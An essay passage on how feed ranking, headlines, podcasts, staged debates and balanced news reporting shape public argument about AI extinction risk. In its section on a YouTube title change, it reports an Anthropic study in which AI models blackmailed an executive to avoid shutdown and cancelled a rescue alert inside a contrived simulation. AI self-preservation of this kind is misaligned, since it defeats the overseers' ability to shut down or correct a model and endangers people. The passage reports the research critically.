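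The third step amounts to a short formula, in which p is the predicted probability of an action and w is its weight:

score = w₁·p₁ + w₂·p₂ + … + wₙ·pₙ

Twitter (now X) published the weights its recommendation algorithm gave to different kinds of engagement in the spring of 2023. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, noted that no major platform had done this before. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists a weight of 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet and 13.5 for a reply. A reply that the tweet's author then engaged with had a weight of 75, according to Social Media Today.

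Suppose a careful post explains why researchers' estimates of extinction risk differ so much, and a provocative post calls everyone on one side of the argument a fool. A user has a 5% chance of liking the careful post and a 0.5% chance of replying to it. For the provocative post, both chances are 3%. If we count only likes and replies and use the 2023 weights, the careful post scores 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.005 × 13.5 ≈ 0.09, and the provocative one scores 0.03 × 0.5 + 0.03 × 13.5 = 0.42.

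| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score, 2023 weights | Score, August 2026 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 5% | 0.5% | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Provocative | 3% | 3% | 0.42 | 0.17 |

The careful post gets more likes, but the provocative one scores more than four times as high, almost entirely because of its replies. The formula gives angry and grateful replies the same weight.

The 2023 weights are now out of date. X published the code of a new system on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land. X described it as a model based on Grok, its language model, which had replaced "every single hand-engineered feature". Researchers told Engadget that this release did little to explain how the platform works. Kumari reports in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* that X published a codebase 10 to 15 times larger in August, this time with the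 weights. Hutchinson (2026) lists the main weights in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*. A like still has a weight of 0.5 and a repost 1, but the weight of a reply has fallen to 5, and copying a post's link now has a weight of 20.

With these weights the provocative post scores about three times as much as the careful one. But if readers had a 0.6% chance of copying the careful post's link, and nobody copied the other, the careful post would score slightly higher. Negative reactions also carry large weights. Business Today's *X reveals what makes posts go viral* lists −234 for a report, about −59 for a mute and −31 for a block. A one-in-2,000 chance that the user reports the provocative post would take 0.117 off its score, enough to erase its lead. The formula therefore favours posts that provoke replies without provoking many reports, mutes or blocks.

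These examples use invented probabilities because outsiders can't see the real ones. Narayanan points out that the models learn how to rank from data about users' past behaviour, which a platform can't release without violating their privacy. He also warns that doubling a post's score does not necessarily double its reach, because reach depends on how users respond and how the system then reacts to them. X also withheld the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks its rules. So the published weights show that X values replies highly, but not whether posts predicting extinction, or posts mocking that prediction, get more replies.

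Advice to creators has followed the weights anyway. After the January release, PiunikaWeb (2026) told them to aim for conversation rather than agreement and to "be slightly contrarian". Someone who took that advice would choose a position because few others hold it, like the commentator who says B to get all the credit.

### What makes people click on a headline

The effect of headlines is easier to isolate than the effect of feeds, because a publisher can randomly assign readers different headlines for the same story. Upworthy, an American website known for its viral headlines, did this thousands of times in the 2010s. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 22,743 of these experiments, covering about 105,000 versions of stories, 370 million showings and 5.7 million clicks. In a headline of average length, each additional negative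 word raised the click rate by 2.3%, while positive words lowered it.

The 2.3% increase is relative to a low starting point. Readers clicked on about 1.5% of the headlines they saw, so one more negative word brought roughly one extra click for every 2,800 showings. An outlet with millions of readers would notice this small effect, but other features of a headline could easily outweigh it. Upworthy's staff also wrote whole headlines rather than adding negative words at random, so the negative headlines may have been more specific or told a better story.

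The type of negativity mattered too. Words expressing sadness raised the click rate, words expressing fear lowered it, and words expressing anger made no clear difference. Fear is the emotion that critics of AI coverage have most in mind, and this result counts against the claim that frightening headlines always get more clicks. It may not hold for AI headlines, since Upworthy specialised in uplifting and indignant human stories, and its readers may have come for those. But the evidence that negative headlines get more clicks is much stronger than the evidence that frightening ones do, and people often cite the first as though it supported the second claim.

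### What ranking adds to a feed

A feed full of angry posts could result from the platform's ranking or from the user's choice of accounts to follow. To separate these causes, Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person and the ten latest tweets from accounts they followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in shuffled order, reporting what they thought the author felt, how the tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see more like it.

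The table shows the difference between the ranked and chronological tweets in standard deviations, a measure of how much the tweets in the chronological feed varied. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| What participants rated | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets only | +0.75 |
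| Anxiety expressed by the author | +0.23 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Twitter's ranking therefore amplified angry tweets much more than anxious ones. If arguments about AI follow the same pattern as arguments about politics, a similar feed would amplify posts attacking "doomers" or AI companies more than posts that only expressed worry.

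Milli and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance, and they got similar results when GPT-4 rated the tweets instead of the participants. But their participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. They also studied the platform before it changed its name, its weights and its ranking model, so their effect sizes are not estimates for X today.

A later study of X gives a reason why replies in particular might cause trouble. Researchers led by Ziv Epstein collected data from 715 American users in September and October 2024, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). They compared users' answers to a standard values questionnaire with the values expressed in the posts those users saw. The accounts people followed matched their values, but the posts that X's ranking amplified tended to clash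 with their values.

Likes and reposts mostly went to posts that users agreed with. Replies, which made up only 6.8% of interactions, often went to posts they objected to, and the ranking appeared to learn disproportionately from replies. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) summarises the study as finding that people engage more with content they disagree with, which is too broad because it seems to be true of replying but not of engagement in general. The study was also observational, so it can't prove that replying caused the mismatch.

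Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, accepted the diagnosis. He told users that predicting replies had been the largest source of "ragebait", posts designed to make people angry, and that X had fixed this in July 2026 by giving the reply prediction a "15x boost" for friends' posts. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* finds only a fourfold increase in the code, with the reply weight rising from 5 to 20 when two users follow each other. Even that would put the careful post slightly ahead in the example above if it came from a friend and the provocative post came from a stranger. The careful post would score 0.125, and the provocative post would score 0.124 after the 25% discount that X applies to accounts the user doesn't follow. Bier said that the change cut ragebait by an order of magnitude, but he was assessing his own product.

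### Whether ranking changes what people think

A feed can show people angrier content without changing what they believe. The largest test of this is *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), which moved randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on both platforms and saw more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content. Their political knowledge, positions on issues and dislike of the other party did not change significantly.

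This is evidence against the view that turning off engagement-based ranking would quickly repair public opinion about AI. The rise in untrustworthy content is also a reason for caution, because a chronological feed still shows whatever an unreliable account posts most often.

An experiment on X had a different result. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned active American users to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one used X more and shifted towards conservative positions on issues including the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations of Donald Trump. Those who moved the other way did not shift back. Neither group changed its party identification or came to dislike the other party more.

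The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Guess and colleagues only tested switching ranking off, which had little effect on X as well. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after ranking was switched off. If something similar happens on Facebook, an experiment that removes ranking after people have used it for years would miss most of its effect. X's ranking promoted conservative posts and demoted those of traditional news outlets, so the result there shows that a feed can move opinions toward what it promotes. It doesn't show that promoting angry content makes people angrier, or that a feed has changed anyone's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe.

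Ranking may also change what people write, which neither experiment could detect. Milli and colleagues point out that this would change everyone's feed, including the chronological feed used for comparison. An experiment that compares two groups of users on the same platform would then underestimate the effect of ranking.

### The objection that ranking only reflects demand

Defenders of engagement-based ranking can say that it gives people what they want. Randomised tests at Twitter showed that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed, and they are free to leave. Research on YouTube also supports this defence. It found that viewers often reached extreme videos through subscriptions and links from other sites, although many people had suspected YouTube's recommendations of leading them there step by step. Alarm can also attract people without a feed. Jeffrey Ladish, the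 founder of Palisade Research, practised by talking to strangers in bars and airports, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. Technical terms meant nothing to them, but they asked to hear more when he told them "I think we might all die".

But people often spend time on things they would rather not see. Participants in Milli and colleagues' study valued the ranked tweets very slightly more than the chronological ones overall, but valued the ranked political tweets less. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) clearly distinguished content that draws engagement from content that an ideal feed would put first. When participants in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) set up feeds according to values they chose, the order was uncorrelated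 with that of their existing feeds. People may give answers that make them look good when asked what they want, so these results don't establish which preference is the real one. They do show that engagement measures only one kind of demand.

Ranking by what users say they want would not necessarily improve the debate either. Milli and colleagues simulated such a feed by picking the ten tweets each person valued most out of about twenty. It contained less anger and hostility, but mostly because it had fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the opponents stayed about the same. In the AI debate, a similar feed might reduce the insults a pessimist sees from sceptics by showing her fewer of their posts, and so fewer of their arguments.

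The objection is much stronger as a defence of the platforms against the accusation that they manipulate people than as a defence of the debate. If users sincerely preferred posts that overstate or understate how many experts expect extinction, a feed that satisfied them perfectly would still leave them misinformed.

### The video that went from "blackmail" to "murder"

None of these experiments and audits sorted posts by what they claimed about AI, so the evidence on AI risk content consists mostly of individual cases. Drew Spartz, whose YouTube channel Species covers AI safety and has more than 300,000 subscribers, described one at an event for content creators in Berkeley. He had made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot turned to blackmail to avoid being switched off. He said the video flopped at first, but reached 10 million views after he replaced "blackmail" in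 the title with "murder", based on a detail he had found deep in the research paper.

This is his own account, given to people who had come to learn how to reach large audiences. Nobody showed the two titles to similar viewers at the same time, and some videos take off late for no obvious reason. Creators also have little reason to give talks about title changes that did nothing, which is the kind of selection Denrell describes among forecasters. The Upworthy results would not have predicted such a jump, because "blackmail" is already a negative word. But ranking could explain part of it. If a new title makes a few more people click, the system predicts more clicks and shows the video to more people, so a small advantage can grow.

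For Anthropic's paper *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues gave AI models control of the email at a fictional company. In the best-known test, the model learned from emails that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut it down. Claude Opus 4, then Anthropic's most capable model, blackmailed him in 96% of runs. In a more extreme test, the executive was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and the model could cancel the alert that would have brought rescuers. Most of the models tested cancelled it in at least some runs. Lynch and colleagues called this set-up extremely contrived and wrote that they had seen no evidence of such behaviour in real use.

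"Murder" is defensible as an accurate description of what the models did inside the simulation. But a title that leaves out the word "simulated" makes it easy for viewers to wrongly conclude that an AI system has killed or tried to kill a real person. The new title also replaced the paper's central finding, blackmail, with its most extreme test.

The video's title makes no prediction, so calibration hardly applies to it. But 96% is a blackmail rate from a scenario designed to provoke blackmail, and a viewer could easily mistake it for the chance that a chatbot will turn on its user. The title also doesn't misrepresent expert opinion, unless the video presents the result as proof that researchers expect AI to kill people.

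The trade-off is hardest to judge when it comes to depth, because a video has room for reasons that don't fit in its title. If the video explained how the researchers built the scenario and what they concluded from it, the word "murder" brought millions of people to a better account of the experiment than they would otherwise have heard. But if most people who saw the title scrolled on, it left them with a worse account. YouTube's view count doesn't include people who saw only the title.

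Spartz's story is also some evidence that speakers adapt to their audience. To get more viewers, he changed which part of the evidence he put first, though not his opinion of AI. He has since moved from industry news towards narrative videos, including several about how superhuman AI might take over the world, because stories appeal to "the most primal caveman emotion".

Sceptics could have taken an equally popular title from the same paper. "Anthropic rigged its AI blackmail test" would have some basis too, since the researchers deliberately closed off the model's easier options, but it would mislead by leaving out that such a test is meant to find out what a model does under pressure. On X, a post with that message might do especially well among people who worry about AI, because they would be the ones to reply. If Epstein's account of replies is right, each reply would bring them more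 such posts. They would then come to know sceptics mainly through the posts that annoyed them most, and sceptics who argue with every prediction of doom would see an equally unrepresentative sample of the people who worry.

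## Podcasts and staged debates

Sceptics and pessimists who know one another mainly through annoying posts could learn much more about each other's views from a podcast. A guest with three hours can explain the reasons for her expectations, and a good host can ask about the weak points. How often this happens depends partly on the format, because long interviews, adversarial debates and short clips reward different things.

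### What each format rewards

Long interviews favour guests who can stay interesting for hours. These include people with plenty of ideas and stories, and probably also Tetlock's hedgehogs, whose one big idea gives them something to say about everything. Hosts need future guests to accept their invitations, so they have a reason to be courteous and may let doubtful claims pass. The editor's main job is to find a title, since few people will commit three hours without some promise of what they will hear.

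Speakers in an adversarial debate know that the audience is judging who wins. Quick answers look good, and a concession looks like defeat even when it is correct. The organiser needs two people who disagree strongly and are preferably famous. Liron Shapira, who hosts Doom Debates, a YouTube show about AI risk, says in *Who Paid $10,000 to Debate Yudkowsky?* (2026) that he has only ever withheld a debate when the opponent was unknown and nobody would have cared to watch it.

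A clip needs a sentence that makes sense on its own. Asking a guest for her p(doom) is an efficient way to get one, because the answer is short and people will argue about it. The editor then cuts her reasons because they take too long. The same recording often supplies both the episode and the clips, so the guest is speaking to two audiences, and the one that hears only the clip may be much larger.

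A long interview can give AI risk more time than most news programmes could, but listeners may miss the best part if it comes late. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, host Dwarkesh Patel spends four hours proposing reasons why AI might not kill everyone, and Yudkowsky explains why he thinks each is wrong. Patel advises listeners who want the crux to skip to 2 hours 35 minutes, where the two spend about 70 minutes on Patel's main remaining reasons for thinking doom unlikely.

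### Who gets invited

Suppose a field has 100 experts. Ten put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0%, ten put it at 90%, and the other 80 put it at 10%. A host who wants a lively conversation books one guest from each end.

| Estimate of the risk | Share of the 100 experts | Share of the guests |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 50% |
| 10% | 80% | 0% |
| 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Average estimate | 17% | 45% |

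Suppose that of 100 experts, 10 dismiss AI risk, 10 are alarmed by it, and 80 fall in between. If a host books one guest from each extreme, the audience sees an even split and hears nobody from the 80. Each extreme looks five times as common as it is, so the booking exaggerates dismissal as much as alarm. If the host had picked two of the experts at random, the chance of getting one from each extreme would have been about 2%, and the chance of getting at least one of the 80 would have been 96%.

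The host can reasonably defend choosing guests from the extremes. Two guests who both put the risk at 10% might agree with each other for an hour, while people at the extremes have often thought hardest about how to defend an unusual view. Hearing from them may serve listeners who want to know the arguments. The line-up misleads listeners only if they also take it as a sample of expert opinion, and the host could prevent that by saying that each guest speaks for about one expert in ten.

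Real AI researchers' views vary more than those of the experts in this example, so a host can find two researchers who disagree sharply without choosing people with fringe views.

Hosts can also interview people from opposite extremes in separate episodes. In April 2025, Patel released Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is still 30 years away* (2025), an interview of just over three hours with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do any mental task a person can. Patel presented the episode as a totally different scenario from his recent interview with the writer Scott Alexander and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected AGI within a few years. Each side had several hours to develop a detailed case, but someone who heard only one interview may not have known they had missed the other side.

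### The arguments on the Lex Fridman Podcast

The best evidence that long interviews contain real arguments comes from *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), a study of the Lex Fridman Podcast, whose episodes typically last two to three hours. The study, first released in 2025 and since extended, covers nearly all of the 493 episodes from April 2018 to March 2026.

They used language models to summarise what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI. Two models then independently broke each summary into conclusions and the premises behind them, and a third compared the results and settled on a final version. The models sorted the premises into five types:

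- factual premises, about what is or was the case
- forecasts, about what will happen
- causal premises, about what leads to what
- definitions
- evaluations, about what is good or bad

LeCun, for example, concluded in his appearance that the catastrophic risks are overstated and manageable. One of his premises was a forecast that people will have AI assistants at least as smart as any AI that tries to manipulate them. Another was the causal claim that such an assistant would block the manipulation much as a filter blocks spam. A third was the factual claim that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough.

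The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy concluded in another episode that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. He compared the task to writing the most complex software ever made, with no bugs, and keeping it that way for a hundred years or more. He added that there is no second chance after an existential catastrophe.

Koçak and colleagues then paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones and had the models look for incompatible premises. They counted a disagreement as a root if it would remain after the others were settled. LeCun and Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable. Their root disagreements include whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether a world with many well-behaved AI systems could recover from a failure.

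The same pattern held across the 209 conclusions about existential risk. The table compares the types of root disagreement with the types of premise the speakers used. The two columns would match if people disagreed about every type of premise equally often.

| Type | Share of root disagreements | Share of premises |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Factual | 19.0% | 38.6% |
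| Evaluative | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Doomers and boomers, as the two camps call each other, seem to disagree mostly about how AI works and what it will do, and much less about present facts or what is worth protecting. Koçak and colleagues summarise the dispute as emergence versus design. Doomers see AI as a process whose abilities and failures people cannot fully foresee, while boomers see it as an artefact whose makers can anticipate and control its behaviour.

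The models did most of the reading, so their accuracy matters. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments, found none that were invented, and had reservations about four. But the reviewers worked from the models' summaries, so they would not have caught a summary that misrepresented the recording.

The models found structured arguments in the interviews, typically with four to seven premises each, which suggests that the speakers offered more than slogans. But depth also requires someone to answer objections, and the study tells us less about this because most of the paired speakers never met. Koçak and colleagues put their arguments side by side. For 76% of the conclusions, the models had to supply at least one premise that the speaker had left unstated. They did this most often for evaluations and definitions. Some premises are too obvious to need stating, but an interviewer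 should ask about others.

Of the 209 conclusions, 87 were optimistic, 106 were pessimistic and only 16 were neutral. This resembles the booking example but is weak evidence for it, because the study counted conclusions rather than people, and someone who puts the risk at 10% could easily have reached a pessimistic conclusion while being far from the extreme.

### Two colleagues disagree about timelines

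In March 2025, the research institute Epoch AI recorded two of its researchers, Erdil and Matthew Barnett, disagreeing face to face. They began with a measurable question, when economic growth would exceed 5% a year for a couple of years in a row. Erdil's median estimate was about 35 years away and Barnett's was 10 to 15, according to Epoch AI's published transcript.

They soon traced their disagreement to what they called agency, the ability to carry out a plan and adapt it when circumstances change. Erdil pointed out that in five years AI models had gone from worse than almost any human programmer to among the best in programming contests. He saw far slower progress in agency. Anthropic's Claude had been trained on many guides to a Pokémon game and could identify what it was supposed to do, yet it took about 72 hours to get out of one cave. Barnett had himself watched a web-browsing agent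 get stuck in loops, but he and Erdil disagreed about how long such failures would last.

Erdil also reviewed predictions he had made in a similar conversation in 2023. He had been too pessimistic about AI's mathematical ability and the revenue of AI companies. Barnett asked whether someone whose corrections all point towards shorter timelines should shorten them further at once. Erdil replied that he had made too few corrections to be sure of a bias. The exchange helped with calibration as well as depth, because the audience heard a forecaster describe his own mistakes.

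Even this episode of Epoch AI's *Epoch After Hours* had a title, "Is it 3 years, or 3 decades away?", that made the disagreement look wider than it was. Three decades is a fair summary of Erdil's view, but Barnett's median for faster growth was 10 to 15 years. Barnett said he was more cautious than Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whose expectations were much closer to three years.

### When nobody objects

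Unlike Erdil, most podcast guests don't have a well-informed colleague opposite them. The BBC reported in December 2024 on 15 health episodes of The Diary of a CEO, Steven Bartlett's popular interview show, which has also featured AI researchers. It counted an average of 14 harmful claims per episode that contradicted the scientific evidence, and found that Bartlett did little to challenge them.

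This gives some reason to worry about AI episodes on similar shows, but the rate of false claims may be very different. A host can look up whether a treatment cures cancer, but no one can look up whether AI will cause human extinction, so a host who doesn't challenge that prediction has not necessarily missed an error. The host could still ask what would have to be true for AI to cause extinction, and how many experts agree that it will.

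The Fridman study can't be used to measure how often hosts ask such questions, because Koçak and colleagues removed Fridman's side of each conversation before analysing it. A premise he challenged hard therefore looks the same in their data as one he accepted without question.

Speakers can take a lack of objections as support. In *Rationalist Podcasts Unite!*, a joint episode with another podcast, Shapira argues that language models plausibly represent meaning the same way human brains do. He says he is no expert in neuroscience or linear algebra, but that he has been waiting a couple of years for someone to contradict him convincingly and is so far "getting away with saying this". His candour is helpful, but the lack of a rebuttal is weak evidence for his claim unless people who could rebut it were listening.

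### Karpathy's decade

In October 2025, Patel interviewed Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, for nearly two and a half hours and titled the episode "AGI is still a decade away". Fortune (2025) reported that Karpathy had "sent shockwaves through the tech world" with a sobering assessment of the industry's progress, and that he thought AGI was at least a decade away.

The conversation started from a narrower point, Karpathy's view that a decade of agents was more likely than a year of agents. According to thezvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, he was responding to people such as OpenAI's Greg Brockman, who had declared 2025 the "year of agents". The programmer Simon Willison noticed the remark because he had just accepted that phrase himself. Willison (2025), in *18th October 2025*, then found that Karpathy was using a more demanding definition, in which an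 agent is something like an employee or an intern one would hire. Useful agents of a simpler kind could therefore already exist in 2025 even if Karpathy was right about the decade.

The Decoder's headline, "AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says agentic AI is years away from matching industry hype," was closer to this. The article also mentioned Karpathy saw practical benefits in existing coding tools.

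Karpathy clarified his position in a post on X soon after the interview. He wrote that his timelines were five to ten times more pessimistic than those heard at an AI party in San Francisco, but still optimistic compared with those of the growing number of AI sceptics. He added that ten years would normally be a bullish forecast for AGI and seemed pessimistic only next to the hype.

Surveys support him on this. The decade he forecast ends in 2035, seven years before the date by which AI Impacts' respondents gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task. The definitions differ, so the gap is approximate, but his forecast was probably earlier than a typical AI researcher's. News coverage presented it as pessimistic because the implied comparison was with the AI industry's forecasts.

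The title and the coverage accurately reported that Karpathy thought AGI was about a decade away, and anyone who listened to the whole episode could learn what he meant. People who saw only the headline missed the definition and the comparison, and without those "a decade" could support nearly any view. Someone worried about AI risk could have used the same interview to warn that a founding member of OpenAI expected AGI within ten years.

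### The Munk Debate

Staged debates are meant to ensure that each side faces an opponent. The best-known one on AI risk was a Munk Debate held in Toronto in June 2023, on the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark spoke for the motion, and LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell spoke against it.

Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it. Afterwards the split was 64% to 36%. Under the usual rule for such events, the side that gains votes wins, so LeCun and Mitchell won, though nearly two-thirds of the audience still disagreed with them.

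A swing of three points could have many causes. If 1,000 people voted both times, it might mean that 30 people changed sides and everyone else stayed put, or that 130 left one side and 100 left the other. It could even arise without either team being more persuasive. Suppose each person in the audience had a 9% chance of switching, whichever side they started on. The supporters would keep 91% of their 67 points and gain 9% of their opponents' 33, which gives

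0.91 × 67 + 0.09 × 33 ≈ 64.

Scoring a debate by the swing in audience votes favours whichever team starts with fewer supporters, because the larger side has more people to lose.

The vote also didn't measure how high people thought the risk was. Two people who both put it at 5% could reasonably disagree about whether that counts as an existential threat. A voter could cut her estimate from 40% to 10% and vote the same way both times, or switch sides because she now understood the word "threat" differently.

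Some of the speakers' arguments also had no bearing on how likely extinction is. Mitchell complained that talk of extinction takes attention away from nearer harms, but that would be equally true if the risk were high. Her underlying disagreement with Bengio might have been about which precautions against extinction would interfere with work on present harms, but a yes-or-no motion gave neither of them much reason to find out.

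### The $10,000 debate

In the spring of 2026, an anonymous X user whose handle begins with "47" challenged Yudkowsky to a debate and put up $10,000. Both accepted Shapira as host. Shapira called the challenger 47F for short and later described him as an "anonymous AI director", but did not know who he was. The $10,000 went to an escrow service, which would release it to Yudkowsky just for turning up. 47F could keep his camera off. He had also given $100 to Shapira's show.

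Shapira thought Yudkowsky accepted on principle, not for the money. Yudkowsky had said people should have some way to show they really wanted to debate him, and $10,000 seemed a good threshold. Shapira added that Yudkowsky's time was worth far more than that per hour and that the movement has billionaires to draw on.

The debate went ahead in early May on Shapira's personal YouTube channel, which he keeps separate from Doom Debates. 47F opened by declaring that he forfeited, then spent much of the time demanding that Yudkowsky disavow violence against AI researchers, which Yudkowsky did several times. Critics objected to the shouting, swearing and interruptions. At least one person who shares Yudkowsky's concerns thought that accepting the debate had been a mistake, and asked him to stop making public appearances. Shapira's notes in *Doom Debates!* for a follow-up broadcast on 8 May list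 a segment on his own "Jerry Springer Moment", a reference to the American talk show famous for its on-air fights.

A payment like this shows that a challenger badly wants a debate, but not that he has anything to add to one. It also changes who gets to take part, since a well-informed sceptic on an academic salary might not spend $10,000 to debate Yudkowsky, while a wealthy person with a grievance might.

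The show also had something to gain. In a later call-in episode, Shapira offered to devote a whole episode to anyone who paid $10,000. He and his producer had discussed raising the same sum to bring Yudkowsky back, because it would be "good content for us". The producer replied that they would just need "a sacrificial lamb to debate him". They were joking, but a debate show needs opponents, and an entertaining opponent is not necessarily the most competent one.

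### Why guests rarely change their minds

Shapira openly takes a side. He puts the chance of doom at 50% by 2040, and he thinks somebody has to frighten the people who are ignoring the danger. But his usual method gets closer to the source of a disagreement than an exchange of speeches would. He treats the case for doom as a train line on which each station is a reason to get off. A guest may get off early because they think superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is a long way off, or later because they think very intelligent systems would be moral. LeCun, on this account, gets off near the end, since he accepts that controlling AI will take work but expects people to manage it.

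Shapira says that more than half of what he says in a debate is an attempt to restate the guest's position, which can take two hours to establish. Even so, guests almost never change their views, and he recalled only one who had, by five percentage points, which he called his greatest victory. He blames habits from punditry and school debating, where people score points and protect their egos instead of revealing what would change their minds.

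His co-host on that occasion, Eneasz Brodski, offered a gentler explanation. He had once changed his mind about religion, but it took months, and no single conversation was responsible. If most people are like him, a host who asks for a new p(doom) at the end of the recording is asking too early.

A guest who doesn't change their mind might also be right not to. Someone who has argued about AI for ten years has probably heard most of Shapira's points already, and hearing an argument again is no reason to change an estimate that already accounts for it. But if guests learn nothing new in two hours, either the debate has not reached the points their views depend on or they are not listening. Shapira named one change in his own views, saying that a conversation with the computer scientist David Duvenaud persuaded him to take more seriously the possibility that people could lose power to AI gradually,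 without a sudden takeover.

A debate may still influence its audience when the guest refuses to change position. Shapira said that viewers were watching about 30,000 hours a month, and many of them presumably had less settled views than the guests. Brodski compared the show to the public debates about atheism in the 2000s, which he described as a sport for the audience. He believed those debates had slowly changed opinion in the United States even though the debaters rarely persuaded each other.

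Shapira also tried a livelier format at a conference in Berkeley in June 2026. He argued in turn that vastly superhuman AI is coming soon, that people will fail to align the first such systems, and that the outcome would be lethal even if they succeeded. Attendees challenged him one at a time, and the audience voted on when to replace the challenger (Shapira, 2026). Splitting the case into three claims makes it easier to find the point of disagreement. But a challenger who needs ten minutes to set out a careful objection may be voted out before finishing.

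### Does the better argument win?

In competitive debating, the organisers usually assign each team a side, and strong teams win from either side. Skill must therefore matter a lot, and the useful question is how much being right also helps a team win.

Suppose the correct side wins 60% of debates. After one debate, a listener who began undecided should move from 50% to 60% confidence in the winning side. If the same side won five debates in a row, each with different speakers, she could be about 88% confident in it. Five wins would justify much less confidence if one brilliant speaker won them all, because his talent could explain the results, or if the organiser chose the opponents for their fame or willingness to pay.

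Nobody seems to have measured the real figure for debates about AI risk. One reason to expect it to be above 50% is that an opponent can challenge a false statement on the spot, which a courteous interviewer may not do. But this works best for claims about present facts, and the Fridman study suggests that the two sides mainly disagree about other things. Neither LeCun nor Yampolskiy could prove on stage that AI will improve gradually or that it won't. When nobody can check the main claims, a confident manner and a memorable analogy probably influence the audience more.

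Erdil and Barnett's conversation ended without a vote, but their disagreement could be tested against later evidence. If AI agents had become reliable at ordinary office work within a few years, that would have favoured Barnett, and if they had kept getting stuck on simple web pages, it would have favoured Erdil. A bet would have made the terms more precise, but even without one, a listener could return to the recording and compare it with what had happened.

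## News reporting when experts disagree

Newspaper reporters can easily tell readers how many experts agree with each side, which staged debates rarely do. Reporters often leave this out. They quote someone who thinks AI could cause human extinction and someone who thinks it won't, give them about the same space, and let readers decide. Critics call this false balance when the evidence or expert opinion strongly favours one side.

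Critics of giving opposing experts equal treatment assume that most experts agree, and that equal treatment hides this and makes readers think experts are evenly split. There is good evidence for most of these assumptions about climate change, but it is much less clear that most experts agree about AI risk.

### How balance distorted climate coverage

Quoting both sides guards against bias in political reporting, and a reporter without the time or training to check a claim can at least find someone who disputes it. On a scientific question, though, the same habit can give a small minority half the article.

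Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*, measured how often this happened in four leading American newspapers, including the New York Times and the Washington Post. They found 3,543 news stories about global warming from 1988 to 2002 and read about every sixth one. Of the stories they read, 340 dealt with whether people were contributing to the warming.

| How the article treated the human contribution | Share of articles |
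|---|---|
| Gave roughly equal attention to both views | 53% |
| Gave both views but emphasised that people contribute | 35% |
| Gave both views but emphasised doubts | 6% |
| Gave only the view that people contribute | 6% |

Boykoff and Boykoff compared the articles with the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. They judged that the 35% came closest to the science, and found a statistically significant gap between the newspapers and the IPCC in every year from 1990. This is a little hard on the early articles, because the IPCC did not report a discernible human influence on the climate until 1995. A reporter who treated the cause as an open question in 1990 was closer to the science than one who did so in 2002.

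Inkstain's blog post *Boykoff revisited* (2008) accepts that false balance was a real problem but objects that Boykoff and Boykoff mixed up questions of science and policy. They also counted articles as biased for balancing calls for immediate, mandatory action against calls for caution. Scientists can agree that people are warming the planet without settling what governments should do about it, so an even-handed article about policy may have been accurate.

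An earlier post, Inkstain's *The Media and Climate Change* (2005), points out that repeated surveys had shown the American public already accepted that greenhouse gases were changing the climate. If so, balanced coverage had done less damage than its critics feared. Boykoff and Boykoff could not settle this, because they studied the content of articles and not their effect on readers.

### What two opposing quotations do to readers

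The usual remedy is weight-of-evidence reporting, in which the reporter presents both positions but also says how much evidence and expert support each has. The psychologist Derek Koehler doubted that this would be enough, because vivid individual cases tend to influence people more than statistical summaries do. He first tested whether it was enough using film reviews, in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016).

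Participants read about ten unnamed films, five that nearly all critics had liked and five that had divided them. For each film, a table gave the number of positive, mixed and negative reviews. Some participants also read an excerpt from the most positive review and one from the most negative, labelled as such. Everyone then estimated each film's overall score out of 100.

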